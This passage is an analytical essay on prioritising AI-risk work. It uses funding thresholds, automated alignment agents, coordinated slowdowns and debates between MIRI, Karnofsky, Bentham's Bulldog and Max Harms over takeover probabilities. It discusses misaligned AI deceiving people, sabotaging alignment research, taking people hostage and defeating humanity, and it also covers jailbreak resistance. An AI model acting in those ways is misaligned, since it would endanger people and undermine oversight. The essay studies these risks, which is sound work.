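Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk it would leave, instead of listing projects one by one. This would help with complements and substitutes too, since a list of separate projects can't show how they affect one another's value. Similarly, Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that even if averting each of several catastrophes would be worth its cost, society shouldn't necessarily avert them all, because paying to avert one leaves less to spend on the next.

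### Factors that don't move until a threshold

Sometimes a small improvement achieves nothing. If alignment research would take eight years and the first dangerous deployment is five years away, finishing the research two years sooner doesn't help, but finishing it three years sooner might save everyone.

A funding threshold can reverse a ranking as the budget grows. In the earlier example of a 10% risk with three factors, suppose each $50m spent on research lowers the chance of misalignment by ten percentage points. A campaign for a licensing rule has no effect below $100m, but at $100m it cuts the chance of deployment from 40% to 10%.

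| Budget | Risk if all of it goes to research | Risk if all of it goes to the licensing campaign |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | 8% | 10% |
| $100m | 6% | 2.5% |

Research is the better use of $50m, but licensing is the better use of $100m. Splitting $100m equally would be the worst choice, because it would leave a risk of 8% and waste the half spent on the licensing campaign. The effect of the first dollar can't be used to rank these options, since the first dollar spent on licensing does nothing.

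Nobody knows exactly where such a threshold is, which makes small contributions more worthwhile. If the campaign is equally likely to need any amount up to $100m, $50m has a 50% chance of being enough. The expected risk is then halfway between 10% and 2.5%, or 6.25%, which is better than the 8% from spending the same money on research. Small contributions can also be valuable when others have already paid much of the cost. If the campaign already has $50m, a funder can get the whole effect by adding another $50m.

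"This only works if we do all of it" is an argument about cost, and it can apply to any factor. People can easily confuse it with the claim that a risk is disjunctive, because both seem to call for doing everything or nothing. In this example the risk is not disjunctive, because catastrophe requires all three failures, but the funder should still pay for either the whole licensing campaign or none of it.

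### How automated research changes the price

Estimates of tractability can go out of date quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten alignment failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

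Five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, and checked the model's scores on several tests. The score was based on how much the method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

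In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the top method for each of the ten failures also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose their own methods, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

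An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid the humans $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, against $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $128 excludes the graphics processors used for training and the work of building the tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two other ways. The humans couldn't see their results and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

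The result is still good evidence that one kind of alignment work now takes much less effort, and two earlier reports support the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced several safety failures with little human help. Anthropic reported that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

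A funder can't treat the 85% as a proportional cut in the chance of misalignment, because it is a cut in failures that a test can detect. In the earlier example of visible and covert misalignment, visible cases contributed only three of the 17 percentage points of risk. Even if agents could remove every visible case at no cost, the risk would fall only to 14%. That reduction would be worth accepting, but she would still have to choose which projects to fund to address the remaining 14 points.

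Chen and colleagues similarly say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that agents can't work on a failure for which nobody has built a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the results of hard-to-supervise research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage the research. Making this kind of research cheaper might then increase the risk, if false confidence led companies to deploy sooner.

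Speed is another limit. The agents could try so many ideas because each one needed only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when an AI has been working on a task for days. If testing one idea took three days, five agents would need about three months to make 150 attempts. Improving a system's capabilities may be easier to automate because the feedback is quicker. Alignment research could therefore fall behind capabilities research even if it becomes cheaper every year.

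Cheap agents also make every new test more valuable, because the agents can't start without one. But Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents off with a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results, so a funder has less reason to pay people for ideas about failures that already have good tests.

The scoring system is a small example of complements too. Chen and colleagues combined an agent's results on several tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on even one test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, while one that closed 40% on all three would score 40%. An ordinary average would reverse the order, giving them 53% and 40%. The researchers chose this rule because they wanted methods that helped on every test, whereas a funder can't choose how the causes of a catastrophe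 combine.

### The price of a slowdown

The effort needed to bring about a coordinated slowdown is harder to estimate, because nobody can try one 150 times and keep the best result. Proposals such as the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 are evidence that some people want a slowdown, and may explain how it could work, but they don't show how much effort it would take to get governments and companies to agree.

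If one company paused voluntarily, that would be better evidence, because it would show that the company was willing to accept the disadvantages of pausing for a while. It still wouldn't show that rivals would do the same, or that the company would keep pausing if they didn't. Suppose a slowdown works only if four leading developers all take part, and each has an independent 70% chance of doing so. The chance that all four take part is then 24%. Guaranteeing one developer's participation raises it to 34%, but if the other three are already certain, guaranteeing the last one raises it from 70% to 100%. Persuading the last developer therefore adds about three times as much to the chance of success as persuading the first, though it may also be harder, because the last developer to agree gains the most from refusing.

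The developers' decisions are unlikely to be independent. If each would stop provided it could check that the others had stopped, a reliable way to verify this might persuade all four at once, while efforts to persuade them one at a time could achieve nothing. We could then infer very little from companies' refusal so far to pause alone about how much effort it would take to get them to pause together.

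In the three-factor example, a slowdown that halved the chance of deployment despite warnings would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. If the slowdown only postponed the same decision by two years, its value would depend partly on how much a given effort in alignment research could achieve in that time.

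## Strategy debates tested for the confusion

When someone bases a strategy on a description of AI risk, one can test whether the description matters by noting what they recommend and why, then restating the risk in the other form. A list of what catastrophe requires becomes a list of what survival requires, or the reverse. If one option still comes out ahead, the reason must be an assumption about which failures are enough to cause catastrophe, which occur together, which influence each other, or how hard each is to change. If no such assumption can be found, the person was relying on the wording. Some debates do not involve this confusion.

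### A charity with too many conditions

*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), a forum post, advises against donating to the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) on the grounds that the case for AI risk is "strongly conjunctive". Five premises must all be true before an AI can improve itself explosively: such self-improvement must be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building AGI, and people must develop AGI quickly. Even then, the Institute is worth donating to only if it can solve the problem of making AI friendly, doesn't make AI more dangerous, doesn't cause great suffering by half-succeeding, and needs the money now.

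The argument can be rewritten to say that donating to the Institute is a mistake if any one of the nine premises is false. This rewording doesn't change the probability. But the post gives no probability for any premise, so readers can judge only by the number of premises, which is higher than it needs to be. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so the premise about economic feasibility already covers two others. Someone who gives logical possibility 90%, physical possibility 60% and economic feasibility 30%, then multiplies, gets about 16%, but the correct probability that all three hold is 30%.

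Getting from "all nine are unlikely" to "a bad choice as a charity" also requires knowing how much the donation could help or harm. Suppose a large donation has only a 5% chance of meeting every condition, but lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point if it does. On average it lowers the risk by 0.05 points, more than a rival charity that is certain to lower it by 0.02 points. But if the donation also has a 10% chance of raising the risk by one point, it raises the risk on average. The number of conditions doesn't determine which case is closer to the truth.

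The post makes a better argument when it compares two risks. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity and some other risk has a 10% chance. AI is six times as large a risk, but if the other problem is at least six times as likely to be solved, working on AI is no better. This argument is about tractability and doesn't depend on whether either risk is conjunctive. A donor should apply it to how much her money raises the chance of a solution, since her help may not be needed on a problem that other people will probably solve anyway.

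The break-even point does depend on how the two risks combine. If they are independent and either is enough for extinction, solving the AI problem lowers the chance of extinction by 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percentage points, while solving the other lowers it by 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 points. The other problem then has to be 13.5 times as solvable as the AI problem to break even. The figure of six is right only if the two disasters never happen together.

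One of the post's objections is about correlation. To improve itself without losing its goals, an AI would have to predict how its improved versions will behave. The objection is that its builders could then use the same algorithms to predict what the AI will do. If so, "the AI can improve itself" and "nobody notices its plans" will seldom both be true. With a 50% chance of each, both would be true 25% of the time if they were independent, but only 5% of the time if the plans go unnoticed in one in ten of the cases where the AI can improve itself.

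This argument assumes that an AI's builders can read its algorithms. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that they can't, because developers now grow neural networks through training and don't understand why a network makes a particular choice. The 2012 objection looks weaker for such systems, though a network might also have trouble understanding itself. The post confuses conjunctiveness with low priority, but it also includes a comparison that could support its advice if someone supplied the numbers.

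### The first AGI project and the ones after it

One forum author estimated a 5.25% risk from the first AGI project and about 25% from all projects, and recommended scalable alignment methods and limits on how many actors can build AGI. The author's model already mixes the two forms. Rewriting it in terms of survival doesn't strengthen or weaken the recommendations, so they must depend on how the later projects relate to the first.

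If every project had an independent 5.25% chance of causing doom, six would bring the total to about 28% and a hundred to more than 99%. The author expects very many projects but puts the total at only 25%, assuming that their outcomes are highly correlated and that the risk per project falls as developers get better at alignment and monitoring through practice and with help from aligned AGIs. These assumptions are plausible, but the 25% is a guess.

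They also affect the two recommendations differently. Suppose ten later projects together bring the total risk to 25%. The projects might fail independently, or they might all depend on whether alignment methods keep working for more powerful systems.

| Why later projects fail | Total risk | Total if there are half as many later projects | Total if methods are half as likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
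| Each for its own reasons | 25% | 15.7% | 15.6% |
| All for the same reason | 25% | 25% | 15.1% |

In the top row, the two recommendations are about equally good. In the bottom row, allowing five projects instead of ten achieves nothing, because if the methods don't work, one project is enough to cause a catastrophe. The strong correlation the author assumes therefore supports scalable alignment more than it supports modest limits on the number of projects, though preventing all later projects would still work.

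The author's main reason for limiting proliferation is that later developers will probably be less careful, and that a lab that has aligned one AGI will have an advantage in aligning the next. So the risk depends on who the later developers are as well as how many there are. Later projects account for nearly 20 of the 25 points of risk, but the post doesn't estimate how much of that comes from careless newcomers and how much from more powerful systems at the leading lab. If newcomers account for 15 points and the leading lab for five, halving the newcomers' risk reduces the total three times as much as halving the leading lab's. If the shares are reversed, halving the leading lab's risk does more.

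The post gives a more pessimistic set of numbers for the first project: 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%, which multiply to about 45%. With those numbers, later projects account for most of the danger only if the total risk is above 89%. Otherwise, the first project deserves more attention than the post's advice suggests, even though the model's structure is unchanged.

There is no confusion here, because the advice follows from claims about later projects that a reader can dispute one by one.

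### A halt or many small improvements

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. It wants an effective worldwide ban on building superintelligence until people can align it. As a first step it recommends an "off switch", which would mean tracking the relevant hardware, restricting advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and planning how to shut that work down.

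MIRI's main argument for a halt is a chain of conditions, although people tend to associate a halt with disjunctive risk. Catastrophe happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, it has the wrong goals, and it is able to defeat humanity. A ban breaks the first link. Suppose the three conditions have probabilities of 95%, 97% and 98%, which multiply to about 90%. Taking ten points off any one of them lowers the risk by between 9.2 and 9.5 points, so a funder has almost no reason, from the structure alone, to prefer one link to another.

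MIRI prefers the ban because it doesn't expect work on the other links to succeed. It thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers, and that many of the problems won't appear until systems are too dangerous to experiment on. It also doesn't expect a well-funded crash programme to help, because too few people can tell a safe solution from a lethal one, and the organisers would have to pick them out from many others with reasons to oversell their own ideas. This is a claim about both tractability and a common cause, since the shortage of good judges would affect every project in the programme.

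MIRI also thinks that restrictions in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. If a careful company stops, a careless one can carry on, and MIRI thinks any superintelligence built with something like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

Holden Karnofsky, who doubted the Institute's usefulness in 2011, has since argued that humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and produces no surprising insights. He thinks aligning systems of roughly human ability might be easy or extremely hard. If it is easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help restrain them. They could also do a lot of alignment research, or produce evidence of danger convincing enough to lead to strict standards.

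So Karnofsky and MIRI disagree about the rule for when misaligned systems cause a catastrophe, as well as about the probabilities. Suppose twenty developers each have an independent 10% chance of building a misaligned system. If one such system is enough for catastrophe, the risk is 88%. If it takes at least five, because the aligned systems can cope with fewer, the risk is about 4%. Halving every developer's failure rate lowers the risk to 64% under the strict rule and to about 0.3% under the lenient one. Ordinary improvements will therefore disappoint someone who believes the strict rule, but seem close to a solution to someone who believes the lenient one. Karnofsky claims only that pessimism shouldn't be the default, not that misaligned systems would be harmless if outnumbered.

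They differ about tractability too. Karnofsky denies that humanity is stuck at the bottom of a "logistic success curve". On this S-shaped curve, a given improvement multiplies the odds of success by the same amount wherever humanity starts, so it raises the probability of success only slightly when success is very unlikely and much more when the chances are about even. The table compares ordinary safety work that doubles the odds of survival with a campaign that has a 10% chance of achieving a permanent halt. It assumes that a halt guarantees survival.

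| Chance of survival with neither | Gain from doubling the odds | Gain from the halt campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | 9.9 points |
| 10% | 8.2 points | 9 points |
| 50% | 16.7 points | 5 points |

The halt campaign ranks first for a pessimist and last for someone who thinks survival is about as likely as not. The total risk affects the ranking for a good reason, because it determines how much the ordinary work can achieve. But this depends on the shape of the curve. If the safety programme had its own fixed chance of solving the whole problem, both gains would shrink in proportion as survival became more likely, and their order would not change.

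The AI systems that Anthropic tested as alignment researchers in 2026 made progress cheaply on failures that people could already measure. This gives modest support to Karnofsky's hopes, but it does little to address MIRI's main worry, which is about failures that appear only when testing is no longer safe.

Even people who want the same policy disagree about what is achievable. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. The project's proposed delay to 2040 might be long enough if alignment needs another ten years of work. But MIRI thinks alignment could easily need several generations, in which case the delay would only postpone the disaster unless people extended it.

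They also disagree about how to persuade others. A 2025 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes incrementalists who think a moderate message keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public has had enough of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one. The review notes that each side thinks its own sincere view is also better publicity. Both could be partly right, since they address different audiences. But a blunt campaign might make moderate requests seem more reasonable, or it might make officials warier of the whole subject. Nobody in the debate has good measurements of either effect.

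MIRI and Karnofsky disagree about whether one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, and about whether effort would achieve more if spent on safety work or on a ban. Neither is misled by how the risk is worded.

### Five ways to survive

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the risk of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. He based this figure on five ways humanity might avoid the disaster.

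| What saves humanity | Chance, if nothing above it does | Share of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 63% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 18.9% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 4.9% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% |
| Nothing | | 2.6% |

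Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and had made each probability conditional on the failures before it, but Harms thought he hadn't taken those failures seriously enough. For example, he expected better alignment methods to work partly because of reinforcement learning and training in many environments, but ordinary training, which has already failed by that stage, uses both.

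Harms suggested combining ordinary training and better methods into one stage with a 91% chance of success. The two 70% figures already imply 91%, so combining the stages leaves the total at 2.6%. But someone asked directly whether alignment will work may hesitate to say 91%. If better methods have only a 40% chance of working after ordinary training fails, the total doubles to 5.2%.

Harms also broke the 60% for a shutdown into five steps. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, work together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the steps come to 33%. Harms uses the kind of reasoning he criticises, and does so knowingly, since he borrows the 80% from an illustration in the review. With 40% for better methods and 33% for a shutdown, the total is 8.7%. That is more than three times the original figure but still far below 90%,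 so most of the gap comes from how likely each of them thinks it is that alignment will work.

Part of that gap came from a misunderstanding about one factor. Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF" to mean ordinary training, but Harms argued at length that RLHF in particular wouldn't be enough. In the comments on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the user 1a3orn argued that the term stood for current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that he should have checked, while another commenter thought the review was unclear. The broader meaning makes the 70% figure easier to defend, but it leaves fewer new methods for the next stage.

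The commenters also disagreed about what counts as safe enough. Harms had asked whether Claude holds the correct position in population ethics. 1a3orn replied that an AI doesn't need to have solved ethics, only to act well in its role and avoid irrecoverable mistakes. Someone using this lower standard could see the same behaviour as Harms and give ordinary training a much higher chance of success.

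Harms listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People might misuse an aligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog had treated this risk separately and put it at about 8%, higher than the risk of a takeover. A single rogue system might hold everyone hostage even if most systems were aligned. Or humanity might gradually lose control by competing with AI. These objections affect priorities as well as the total risk estimate, since better alignment methods wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse.

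### Where the ban is hidden

Harms's most useful objection for choosing a strategy is that the 2.6% estimate already accounts for possible bans. Bentham's Bulldog counts a possible global ban among the reasons nobody might build superintelligence, and his shutdown stage relies on another ban. Harms objects to treating the possibility that people will stop as a reason not to worry, because MIRI is asking them to stop.

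By Bentham's Bulldog's figures, the risk would be 7.2% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8) if nobody could ever stop AI development. It would be about 6.5% if the 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence came entirely from technical obstacles. This is the figure to compare with MIRI's 90%, which also assumes no aggressive policy response. The gap is still very large, but smaller than the gap between 90% and 2.6%.

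Harms also says that anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of doom if people build superintelligence is overconfident or uninformed. He would prefer to use only two stages and count a ban after a near miss as not building superintelligence. With that grouping, Bentham's Bulldog's figures give a 3% chance of doom if people build superintelligence and never shut it down. This is below Harms's 5% threshold, while the 7.2% figure is above it.

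The two numbers differ because learning that nobody shut the AI down is different from making a shutdown impossible. In most of the worlds where nobody shuts the AI down, it is aligned and doesn't need to be shut down. Taking away the option of a ban doesn't make the AI any safer, so a funder deciding whether to protect that option needs the 7.2%.

### Whether the total changes the plan

Bentham's Bulldog worried that readers of the book would conclude that only a ban matters. He preferred to say that alignment research is hugely important and that the world should do more to reduce the risk. Harms replied that Yudkowsky and Soares agree with both statements, and that he works on alignment himself. In his view, the disagreement is over whether the present course of safety work is enough, or whether the world has to slow AI development sharply until researchers understand the problem better.

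Their probabilities could still give them different priorities. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares think it's an easy call that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, but they don't think it's an easy call that humanity will build it soon. The table compares Bentham's Bulldog's figures with those of a hypothetical pessimist who shares that view and puts the total risk at about 61%. It shows how many percentage points of total risk each of them would expect to remove by lowering the probability of each condition by ten points.

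| Condition for catastrophe | Bentham's Bulldog | Risk removed | Pessimist | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 0.3 | 70% | 8.7 |
| Ordinary training doesn't make them safe | 30% | 0.9 | 98% | 6.2 |
| Better methods don't make them safe | 30% | 0.9 | 95% | 6.4 |
| Nobody shuts them down in time | 40% | 0.6 | 95% | 6.4 |
| They can defeat humanity | 80% | 0.3 | 98% | 6.2 |

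If ten points of progress takes the same effort everywhere, Bentham's Bulldog should put alignment first and the pessimist should put not building the systems first, which matches what the participants emphasise. But the pessimist should also value ten points of progress on better methods about seven times as much as Bentham's Bulldog does. Pessimism about the outcome therefore doesn't justify neglecting alignment research. To justify that, the pessimist needs to believe that research won't achieve those ten points, or that preventing construction takes less effort.

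They also disagree about what a near miss would cause. Bentham's Bulldog expects a serious one to lead to a ban, and told Harms that the first murder by an AI might be enough. Harms thinks governments would more likely close civilian projects and race one another to build superintelligence for themselves. If Harms is right, waiting for a frightening accident could make things worse, so even someone who accepts every other figure in the review would have a reason to seek a ban now.

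On the podcast Doom Debates, the host, who puts the risk at 50%, and Bentham's Bulldog, who puts it below 10%, agreed that a global pause might be necessary. Their estimates differ more than fivefold, but this did not lead them to opposite policies. However, agreeing that a pause might be necessary is weaker than agreeing to pause now, and it doesn't show that they would spend a budget in the same way. A commenter on Harms's reply argued that even a risk of 0.01% should have people working extremely hard on the problem. That may be a good reason to act, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a ban and research.

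Other people judge a strategy by the total risk. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges attacks the argument that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, so the only rational response is a long or permanent ban. Gyges thinks AI is dangerous in roughly the way that physics and biology are, perhaps more so, and rejects the ban because doom isn't nearly certain. This is a fair answer to the claim that a ban is the only rational response, but it doesn't show that a ban would be a bad one. If the risk were 20% and a ban could halve it, a funder would still have to consider the ban's drawbacks and what else could halve the risk.

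### Patterns across the four debates

The clearest mistakes came from treating a summary of the risk as a reason for a policy. The 2012 post used "strongly conjunctive" as grounds for "bad charity", and people on both sides of the debate over a ban used the probability of doom as grounds for their policy. In each case, a better argument was available that compared what different actions would achieve.

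The strategies also don't match the labels as people tend to expect. MIRI wants to halt development, which is supposed to be the response to a disjunctive risk, but it argues for this mainly on the grounds that one link in a chain is easier to break than the others. Bentham's Bulldog describes a risk that needs five things to go wrong, yet he favours a wide range of work instead of looking for the link that is easiest to break.

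The headline probabilities are hard to compare because they are based on different assumptions about what people will do. MIRI assumes that governments don't act (90%), Bentham's Bulldog assumes that they sometimes do (2.6%), and the forum author assumes that developers learn from earlier projects (25%). An estimate that is low because it assumes a future ban is not evidence against campaigning for one.

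None of the four debates includes an estimate of how much a given amount of money or work would change any factor. The 2012 post came closest by comparing how solvable two risks are, but it used letters instead of numbers for both probabilities.
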